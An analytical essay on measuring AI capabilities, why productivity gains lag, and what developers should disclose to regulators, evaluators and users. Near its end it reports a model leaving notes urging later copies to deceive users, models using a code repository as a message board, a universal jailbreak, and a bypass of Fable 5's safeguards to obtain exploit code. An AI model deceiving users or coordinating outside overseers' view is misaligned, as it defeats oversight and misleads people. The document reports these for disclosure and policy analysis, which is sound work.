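In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and others have no single right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but like open-world evaluations, they are slow to grade because they depend on human judgement.

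METR is also trying out measures with no maximum score. One is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Contestants can keep looking for gains, so this test should stay useful longer than a fixed list of tasks. But it is a single task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

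Another pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), tested people working with models rather than models alone. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This shows how much more one model helps people than the other on this task, but not the limits of either model's ability.

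### What would show that tests have recovered

METR's next few measurements could show whether its new tasks are hard enough. The strongest public models should fail a good share of the longest tasks, and METR should have measured human times for most of those. The top of the confidence interval should again be less than five times the bottom. Whether METR counts cheating runs as failures or excludes them should make little difference to the results. These conditions should still hold a year later, since the January suite became inadequate so quickly.

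A test could meet all these conditions and still not predict what people can do with a model. Naam argues that current tests predict this badly. From the companies' published data on their own research work, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. After allowing for that, the benchmark figures are still three to four times too high.

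Evaluators could test their predictions as OpenAI does in the fifth step of its simulation. Before a release, they would publish forecasts of how often the model will succeed at particular jobs in software, accounting and medicine, and afterwards count the successes in real workplaces. They should include jobs that the previous model could not do, since replayed conversations contain few of those. If the forecasts were roughly right for several models in a row, people would not have to wait for users to find out what a new model can do at these jobs.

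## From discovered capability to productivity

People who agree about what a model can do still disagree about why companies gain so little from it. Some expect the gains to come with better models. Others think users have yet to learn what current models can do, or that companies must first reorganise their work.

An accountant might leave a model's ability to spot forged invoices unused for several reasons. She may not know about it. Checking the model's answers may take as much work as reading the invoices herself, or the model may miss too many forgeries. Her firm's procedures may not include a step where she could use it. Only the first reason is a problem of discovery, and an observer can't tell from low use alone which reason applies.

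### How OpenAI measures unused ability

In its January 2026 study of the capability overhang, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. The company calls this quantity "thinking capabilities". It compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay about $20 a month and have the same access to reasoning models. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

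Part of this gap comes from heavy users sending more messages, but they also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as typical users. Even excluding their use of programming tools, OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens in total as the typical subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used, on average, three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. A $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in Pakistan, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, subscribers there may be unusually keen users. The averages therefore don't show that the typical Pakistani uses AI more deeply than the typical Dutch person.

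Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning a model does, which can be quite different from how much the user benefits. A model reasons longer about a hard question, but it may also reason longer about a badly worded one. Someone who wants two recipes a week loses nothing by using a seventh as many tokens as a programmer. The figure for OpenAI's employees suggests that knowing the models well leads people to use them more, but these employees also do the kind of work models are best at.

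Figures on untried tools are better evidence of ignorance. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Few of those who hadn't tried these tools can have rejected them because of bad experiences in ChatGPT, though some may have had no data to analyse. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The same pattern would appear if only people whose work suits these features could gain from them.

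OpenAI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because if countries are poorer because their people use too little AI, using more of OpenAI's products is an obvious remedy. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the study on the day the company announced new offers to governments in education, health and training. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the OpenAI programme that makes those offers. The sevenfold gap may still be correct, but it does not show how much anyone would gain by closing it.

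### A lack of skill or a weak product

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests that talk of a capability gap is a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that it lacks product-market fit, a product that many people want enough to keep using. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day.

Evans's figures do not establish his conclusion that most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sent 900 messages could have used it every day, and someone who signed up in November had only two months to send any. His figures also cover all users, while OpenAI's sevenfold gap is between paying users.

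Evans's explanation for low use is more persuasive than his arithmetic. A chatbot presents an empty box, and many people can't think of anything to type into it. A better model would not help them, and a chatbot may be the wrong form for their work. Evans expects much of the value to come from new products built on top of the models, and sees no reason why OpenAI in particular should invent them. If he is right, most people will never need to discover what a model can do, because an application builder will discover it once and put it into a product. An accountant, for example, will find that her invoice software now flags forgeries.

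OpenAI could test this by teaching a random half of a group of its typical subscribers to apply ChatGPT to their jobs, and giving the other half a purpose-built tool that runs on the same model. If many more people were still using the tool than ChatGPT after three months, the product would be a better explanation for low use than a lack of training.

### Why the gains come late

Economists have a general account of why a powerful technology can spread widely before it raises productivity. In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg studied technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many industries can use these technologies, which keep improving, but each industry must make further inventions of its own to benefit. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric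 motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Suppose that a firm produces $1 million worth of work a year. In the first year it gets access to an AI model, and its staff spend a tenth of their time redesigning procedures and learning the new tools:

| Year | Output | Change from the old process | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
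| 2 | $1,050,000 | +$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 3 | $1,100,000 | +$100,000 | +$50,000 |

The firm comes out ahead only in the third year. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Measured productivity dips at first because the firm's accounts record the lost output but not the new procedures and skills its staff have created. Later, measured productivity is overstated because the firm is drawing on that unrecorded investment.

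Disappointing early results therefore fit this theory, but a useless technology would produce them too. Anyone who explains low gains by the J-curve has to say when the gains should arrive.

Firms may also never make the investment. Suppose an accounting firm would have to spend $20,000 of staff time to work out a reliable way to check invoices with a model, and the method would save each firm that used it $15,000. Any firm that did the work for its own use would lose $5,000. If 50 firms could use the method, they would save $750,000 together, but each would do better to wait for another firm to work it out and then copy it. Firms therefore make too few discoveries that are expensive to work out but cheap to copy.

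An application builder can get around this by selling the method. At $5,000 a customer, it would earn $250,000 from the 50 firms, and each firm would still save $10,000. A developer also has a reason to pay for such discoveries, because each new use increases sales of its model. OpenAI's training programmes may therefore be both marketing and a sensible answer to the problem. Neither the builder nor the developer has much reason to serve a trade with five firms. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that the makers and users of a general-purpose technology both invest too little and too late, because each ignores what its own inventions are worth to the other.

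### Workers who hide their methods

The same problem arises inside a company. Suppose a clerk in a team of 20 finds a way to save five hours a week with a chatbot. If she shares it and it works for everyone, the company gains 100 hours a week. But she may gain nothing, or get more work to fill the five hours, whereas she could keep that time for herself by not telling anyone.

In *Making AI Work*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick calls workers who hide their use of AI "secret cyborgs". Some have heard that their company punishes improper use of AI. Others are known for excellent work and suspect their reputation would suffer if colleagues knew how they did it. Many expect that management would respond to any time saved by cutting jobs. Mollick reports that use of companies' official chatbots tends to level off at about 20% of staff, while over 40% of workers say they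 use AI at work and privately report large gains.

The two percentages come from different groups, so the difference between them does not measure secrecy. Some of those workers may be using their own accounts openly. Mollick's claims about large gains also rest partly on self-reports, such as an American survey in which workers said AI had cut 90-minute tasks to 30 minutes.

His remedy has three parts, which he calls leadership, lab and crowd. Leaders should say where staff are free to experiment, describe what work will look like afterwards, and reassure people that they won't lose their jobs for revealing a faster method. They should also pay for discoveries. If the clerk's time costs the company $40 an hour, her method is worth $4,000 a week, and the company would recover a $10,000 bonus in under three weeks.

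The crowd is everyone who tries AI on their own work. Mollick expects experienced staff to be best at this, because they can quickly tell whether an answer is any good. The lab is a small central team, drawn partly from the most enthusiastic members of the crowd, that turns the crowd's methods into simple tools and distributes them. It also writes the company's own benchmarks and builds processes that today's models can't run, to retry with each new model. A company that does this has a test built from its own work, which most evaluators lack, and will quickly notice when a new model can do a job that the last one could not.

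Mollick bases this advice on conversations with companies and does not report testing it. But the incentives he describes are real, and better models will not remove them, because a worker who fears for her job has more to hide when a model can do more of her work.

### What changed between the two diagnosis trials

In the trials with doctors and GPT-4, the doctors gained little until their way of working changed, even though everyone could have known about the model's ability. How far this conclusion applies depends on how the trials were designed.

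Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 of 50 physicians, chosen at random, access to GPT-4. All 50 could use their usual references. Each had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients, naming three possible diagnoses for each case, listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, choosing one and proposing next steps. Physicians who did not know who had used GPT-4 graded the answers. The group with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 did far better working alone, but with a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined.

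Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write better prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software, might help. Doctors may also have seen correct suggestions and dismissed them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The saved transcripts could help by showing whether the right diagnosis appeared on the doctor's screen. If it did and the doctor passed over it, the problem was trust or habit; if it did not, the doctor had not discovered how to get it out of the model.

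In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians and a version of GPT-4 that the team had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. A team member first showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. One group saw the model's opinion before answering and scored 85%. The other group wrote down its own answers first, then received the model's opinion and a comparison of the two, and scored 82% after revising.

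No group in this second trial used GPT-4 in the old, unguided way. The 75% baseline comes from the first drafts of the doctors who consulted the model afterwards, so some of their improvement may come from reconsidering their answers. The doctors were also more used to AI. Only 31% used it less than once a month, compared with 58% in the first trial. Everett and colleagues add that OpenAI may have updated the model between the trials, although its score without a doctor was about the same in both.

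Later, a trial on kidney disease tested a newer model, GPT-5, as *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports. One way to compare the results is to ask how much of the distance between unaided doctors and the model alone the assisted doctors covered:

| Trial and set-up | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the distance covered |
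|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, used as doctors liked | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4, own answer first | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-4, model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The shares are approximate because the trials scored different things and the first trial's results are medians. The kidney trial also gave its unaided doctors no other references, which makes AI look more helpful. Even so, doctors with the much stronger GPT-5 covered about the same share as doctors with GPT-4 and a good procedure. On this evidence, a better model raises what doctors could achieve, and the procedure strongly affects how much of that they achieve.

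Somebody had to invent that procedure, so it is a small example of the complementary inventions that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. It consisted only of a set of instructions and a short demonstration, and it was imperfect. When doctors gave their own answers first, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model had instructions to ignore the doctor's view at that stage but evidently did not. Software that withheld the doctor's answers until the model had finished would fix this.

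In the group that consulted the model second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Before adopting the procedure, a hospital would want to know how harmful those 12 declines might have been.

Other studies also do not separate these causes. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors did better on test cases when they used AI after a tailored course, but it compares them with the same doctors before the course, and those who finished it were probably already keen on AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares consulting an AI agent during a diagnosis with consulting it afterwards. Residents did the first and junior specialists the second, so the effect of the workflow is hard to separate from that of the doctors' experience.

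### Programmers who felt faster

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and METR has studied them repeatedly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

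They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On a task that would take two hours without AI, they would have thought they had finished in 1 hour 36 minutes when they had taken about 2 hours 23 minutes.

These models are now long out of date, so the trial is no guide to what AI does for programmers today. It does show how badly users can misjudge a tool that they have used for dozens of hours. The programmers were free to ignore AI even when they had permission to use it. Had they known which tasks it would speed up, and cared only about speed, permission could hardly have slowed them down. Discovering what a model can do includes discovering what it can't, and here the users had not done so. (Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a little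 slowness in return.)

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers' over-optimism, the model's low reliability, its lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects, the projects' large size, and the programmers' close familiarity with them. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. It was unclear whether better prompts or more computation would have helped. Programmers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which counts against lack of practice as the cause.

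In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the true gain likely to be larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

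An experiment can miss a large effect if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI would cut her total from 20 hours to 16. If she submits only the other six, the experiment will show no gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speedup in METR's data at 6%, and at 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing people and tasks.

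If programmers now hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, they must believe they know which tasks those are, but the first trial gives reason to doubt their judgment.

### Seven people with the same tool

METR also tried a method that does not require anyone to work without AI. It took 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, and METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

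METR treats these factors as upper limits on the real gain in productivity. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, but they tended to be too high, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against. People also spend much of their day on other things, so someone who works four times as fast during four hours of programming and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in the sample METR checked.

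The spread among the seven is more interesting than the level. The highest factor was almost nine times the lowest, although all seven worked for the same employer in the same month with the same tool. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one. This suggests that part of the difference comes from a way of working that colleagues could copy. But seven people with different jobs are too few to confirm this. Some work is easier to divide among several agents, and the extra tasks may have been worth less.

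METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. Someone who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast, but the gain in value is small if the project barely needed a dashboard. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable at the time of the survey, up from 1.3 times a year earlier.

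Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they had good reason to be enthusiastic. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains, of tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of two of them in public, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Better models clearly account for some of the productivity gains. In METR's later pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast on one programming task as people with the older Opus 4.6, without any reorganisation. However, the task was well suited to agents, and participants had eight hours with no other work to do.

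### What reaches the company's accounts

Eight in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies said that AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was essentially the same as a year earlier (*The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Meanwhile, FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of companies using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%, and the share of large companies scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40%.

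The share can stay flat while gains grow, because a company whose profit from AI doubled still counts once. The figures also fit almost every explanation in this dispute. Workers may be keeping the time they save, as Mollick thinks. Companies may be at the bottom of the J-curve, or the respondents may be wrong about their own productivity, as METR's programmers were.

In the survey's previous edition, the companies that gained most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned how people work, according to FM magazine's *Transformation-focused companies are outpacing others in AI*. This hints that reorganisation helps, but it is only a correlation. Well-run companies may be better at both gaining from AI and redesigning work, and companies that have already seen large gains have more reason to redesign.

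A company with many similar offices could find out what is holding it back. All the offices would have the same model, and the company would draw lots to decide which kind of help each one gets:

- a list of tasks that the model does well and badly, with examples, which tests whether people lack knowledge
- unlimited use at no charge to the office's budget, which tests whether cost holds them back
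- a specialist who checks the model's answers, which tests whether they are avoiding its mistakes
- a new procedure that makes the model part of the job, which tests habit and organisation
- a stronger model and nothing else

Some offices should get no help, and others several kinds at once, since a list of good uses may have no effect until the procedure changes. The company would measure correctly finished work per dollar, including the specialist's wages and the cost of the model, for at least a year, because a new procedure may lower output at first. It would also need some offices where staff have paid time to experiment but no list. If those staff find most of the uses on the list, and others that are not on it, then users can make these discoveries when they are paid for the time.

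The company has to randomly assign whole offices rather than individuals because colleagues copy each other. This requires a larger trial. If each office has ten people and a tenth of the variation in output lies between offices, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many people as it would if it assigned them individually.

### Ideas that still need testing

Scientists have taken up AI quickly, mostly without help and well before agreeing on what it is good for. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey of researchers in which 58% used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year before, but only 27% felt adequately trained. Among US respondents, only 22% expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

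Even a good idea from a model still has to be tested, as a case in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* shows. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés thought this could have saved years. But a team that did not already know the answer would still have had to test the hypotheses, and its laboratory could test only so many at a time. Faster testing would help that team more than a better source of hypotheses.

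## What should be disclosed, and who should get access

People need to know what a model can do, whether they are accountants who could use its abilities or banks that must defend against them. If developers know what their models can do, lawmakers can require them to disclose it. If developers' own tests miss too much, evaluators need access to the models. If users make the discoveries, they need freedom to explore and a place to report what they find. Existing rules do a little of each, but focus mostly on dangerous abilities.

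### What developers must report by law

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose models and places stricter duties on those whose models could pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which also expects them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

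Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), members of 46 state legislatures had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026.

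| Law | In force | Reports on use inside the company | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | For new models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | A description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
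| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Confidential quarterly summaries | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to disclose that its model can spot forged invoices. This limit is sensible, but the law also relies on developers to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

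*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure written promises, not what companies do, and some frameworks have probably changed since. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more.

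SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation when a framework says the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate". The fine also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, but a weak one, because $1 million is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in June 2026.

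### Telling application builders

Under a separate rule in the EU Act, a developer must give companies that build its model into their products enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and must keep that information up to date. At a minimum, the information must include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the inputs it accepts, the technical means of connecting to it and the kinds of data used in training.

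An intended task is one the developer already has in mind, so a rule requiring developers to disclose intended tasks makes them share what they know but doesn't make them find out more. Suppose a small company wants to sell a tool that spots forged invoices. If the developer never tested its model on this, it can truthfully list "document analysis" as an intended use and leave the company to find out whether the model can spot forgeries.

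A shallow account could give customers false confidence, as Ted Sanders of OpenAI warned. A developer could reduce this risk by reporting the set-up, token budget, number of attempts and success rate for each ability it has measured, and by naming important fields in which it has run no tests. The company with the invoice tool would then know that it had to run its own trial before selling anything.

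The company would learn from this trial how often the model misses a forgery, which the developer and other customers would also like to know. But the company has little reason to tell them, because its competitors can use the same model. A developer that wants such results may have to compensate the company, for instance by giving it free use of the model in exchange for a report that the developer can publish after a year.

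### Models at work inside the company

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out what developers should report about models that shape their own research or infrastructure, for example by writing training data or evaluating other models. They include models that customers can also use, because a public model can do this sensitive work too. Their proposal has four categories:

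| Category | What the developer might report | What disclosure could cost | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, and how internal models differ from public ones in fields such as hacking | Rivals learn about its research strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work without supervision, and how much of their work people review | Rivals learn its methods, and the public may object to them | Publish a summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
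| Safety measures | How it monitors the models, and how it has tried to defeat that monitoring | Attackers learn where the weak points are | Share sensitive details only through secure channels |
| Governance | Who can use the models, which uses it forbids, and how staff report problems | Poor procedures damage its reputation | Agree to keep outside reviews confidential |

Mandatory disclosure can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it would have to publish whatever its internal reviews found. Confidential reporting to a regulator reduces this disincentive, but the public and application builders still don't learn what the reviews found.

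Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think companies can answer with little effort: which worrying behaviours a company watches for, which safety measures it uses, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones. Outsiders could use the last answer to estimate how far their knowledge lags behind the company's.

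They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview only six weeks before the company announced it, so a strictly quarterly report could have missed the whole period in which they learned how well it could hack. Reporting after significant changes would help, but only if the company recognises the change and admits it.

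Outsiders would also struggle to check such reports. In 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues cite this assessment as an example of how to do such checks. They also describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses, even though the company's staff knew these systems far better than he did.

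### What evaluators need

Evaluators need more than permission to send a model prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning and without its safety filters | The basics, such as the standing instructions and tools the model gets | A minor update |
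| 2 | Also see the probabilities behind each answer and some internal activity, and train the model on new data | Also the methods and sample sizes of its own tests | A large improvement in ability |
| 3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings in full | Also its complete test reports and details of its training data | An exceptional jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long, and the model gives each one a 40% probability after writing the ones before it. The model will produce the whole answer about once in 9,500 attempts (0.4¹⁰). An evaluator who can only read answers would probably miss it in 1,000 tries, but one who can see the token probabilities could calculate the rate from a single pass through the text. The calculation works only if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for, and it is much less helpful for a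 long task that a model could complete in thousands of ways.

Developers have reasons to be careful. Outsiders can use the same probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and Tlaie's team think that companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already invite outside tests that no law requires. This shows that companies find today's limited access worthwhile, but they might not gain from granting more.

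Time is often the resource outside evaluators lack most. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can repair faulty tests and build new ones, but the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to delay the release.

The model may also change while the evaluators are working. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government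 evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that final version. Transformer concluded that developers should not decide whether such a model is safe to release.

OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, and a few more days of access would have let the institute check. A rule that evaluators must see the final version would increase confidence in the result more than a longer look at an earlier version would.

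OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports before publication raises a different concern. Readers also can't assess the assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper limit on future models, because METR based them on confidential information from OpenAI. A developer can reasonably insist on removing trade secrets or instructions for an attack. A better contract would set a time limit for those cuts, give the developer no power over the conclusions and require the evaluator to mark every cut.

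### Protection for testers and channels for users

METR and the UK institute test models under agreements with developers, but independent researchers usually have no such agreement. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who does this to expose a problem can lose her account or face a lawsuit.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form so that others could reproduce it. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw may affect, since a technique that works on one developer's model often works on another's.

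A promise of this kind could also protect people who misuse a model and call it research. Developers can limit that danger by protecting only testers who use registered accounts, leave other people's data alone and report their findings privately before publishing them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a programme through which security researchers can report ways around the hacking safeguards of its public model, Claude Fable 5. An accountant who finds that a model can spot forged invoices has no similar place to report it. A form for reporting new abilities could ask for the model version, the full set-up, the number of attempts, including failures, and how she checked the answers. Developers and evaluators could then try to reproduce her result, which would help weed out lucky guesses and false reports.

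In September 2026, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models soon after staff observe it, even if they have not yet explained or fixed it. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes left notes telling later copies of itself to deceive users. One note included a plan to make up missing historical information and admit this only if somebody asked.

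Another report describes how several models used one of OpenAI's internal software repositories as a message board. OpenAI noted that such contact can make models more capable and means that separate runs may not be independent. An evaluator who counted the runs as independent attempts could overestimate what one model can do alone.

Outsiders could not have found most of these problems, because the models were unreleased or still in training. Publishing incidents before they are fully explained is also an improvement, since a company can otherwise delay a report until its investigation ends. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents to publish.

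### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in response to a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

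On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

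The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) identifies the partner as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

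If Anthropic is right, the technique got past a safeguard but gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the older models can check it. The government had reason to worry about any hole in the safeguards, because the model's unrestricted version was so good at hacking and a narrow technique might lead to a broader one.

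The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The decision to lift the controls therefore does not show that officials accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

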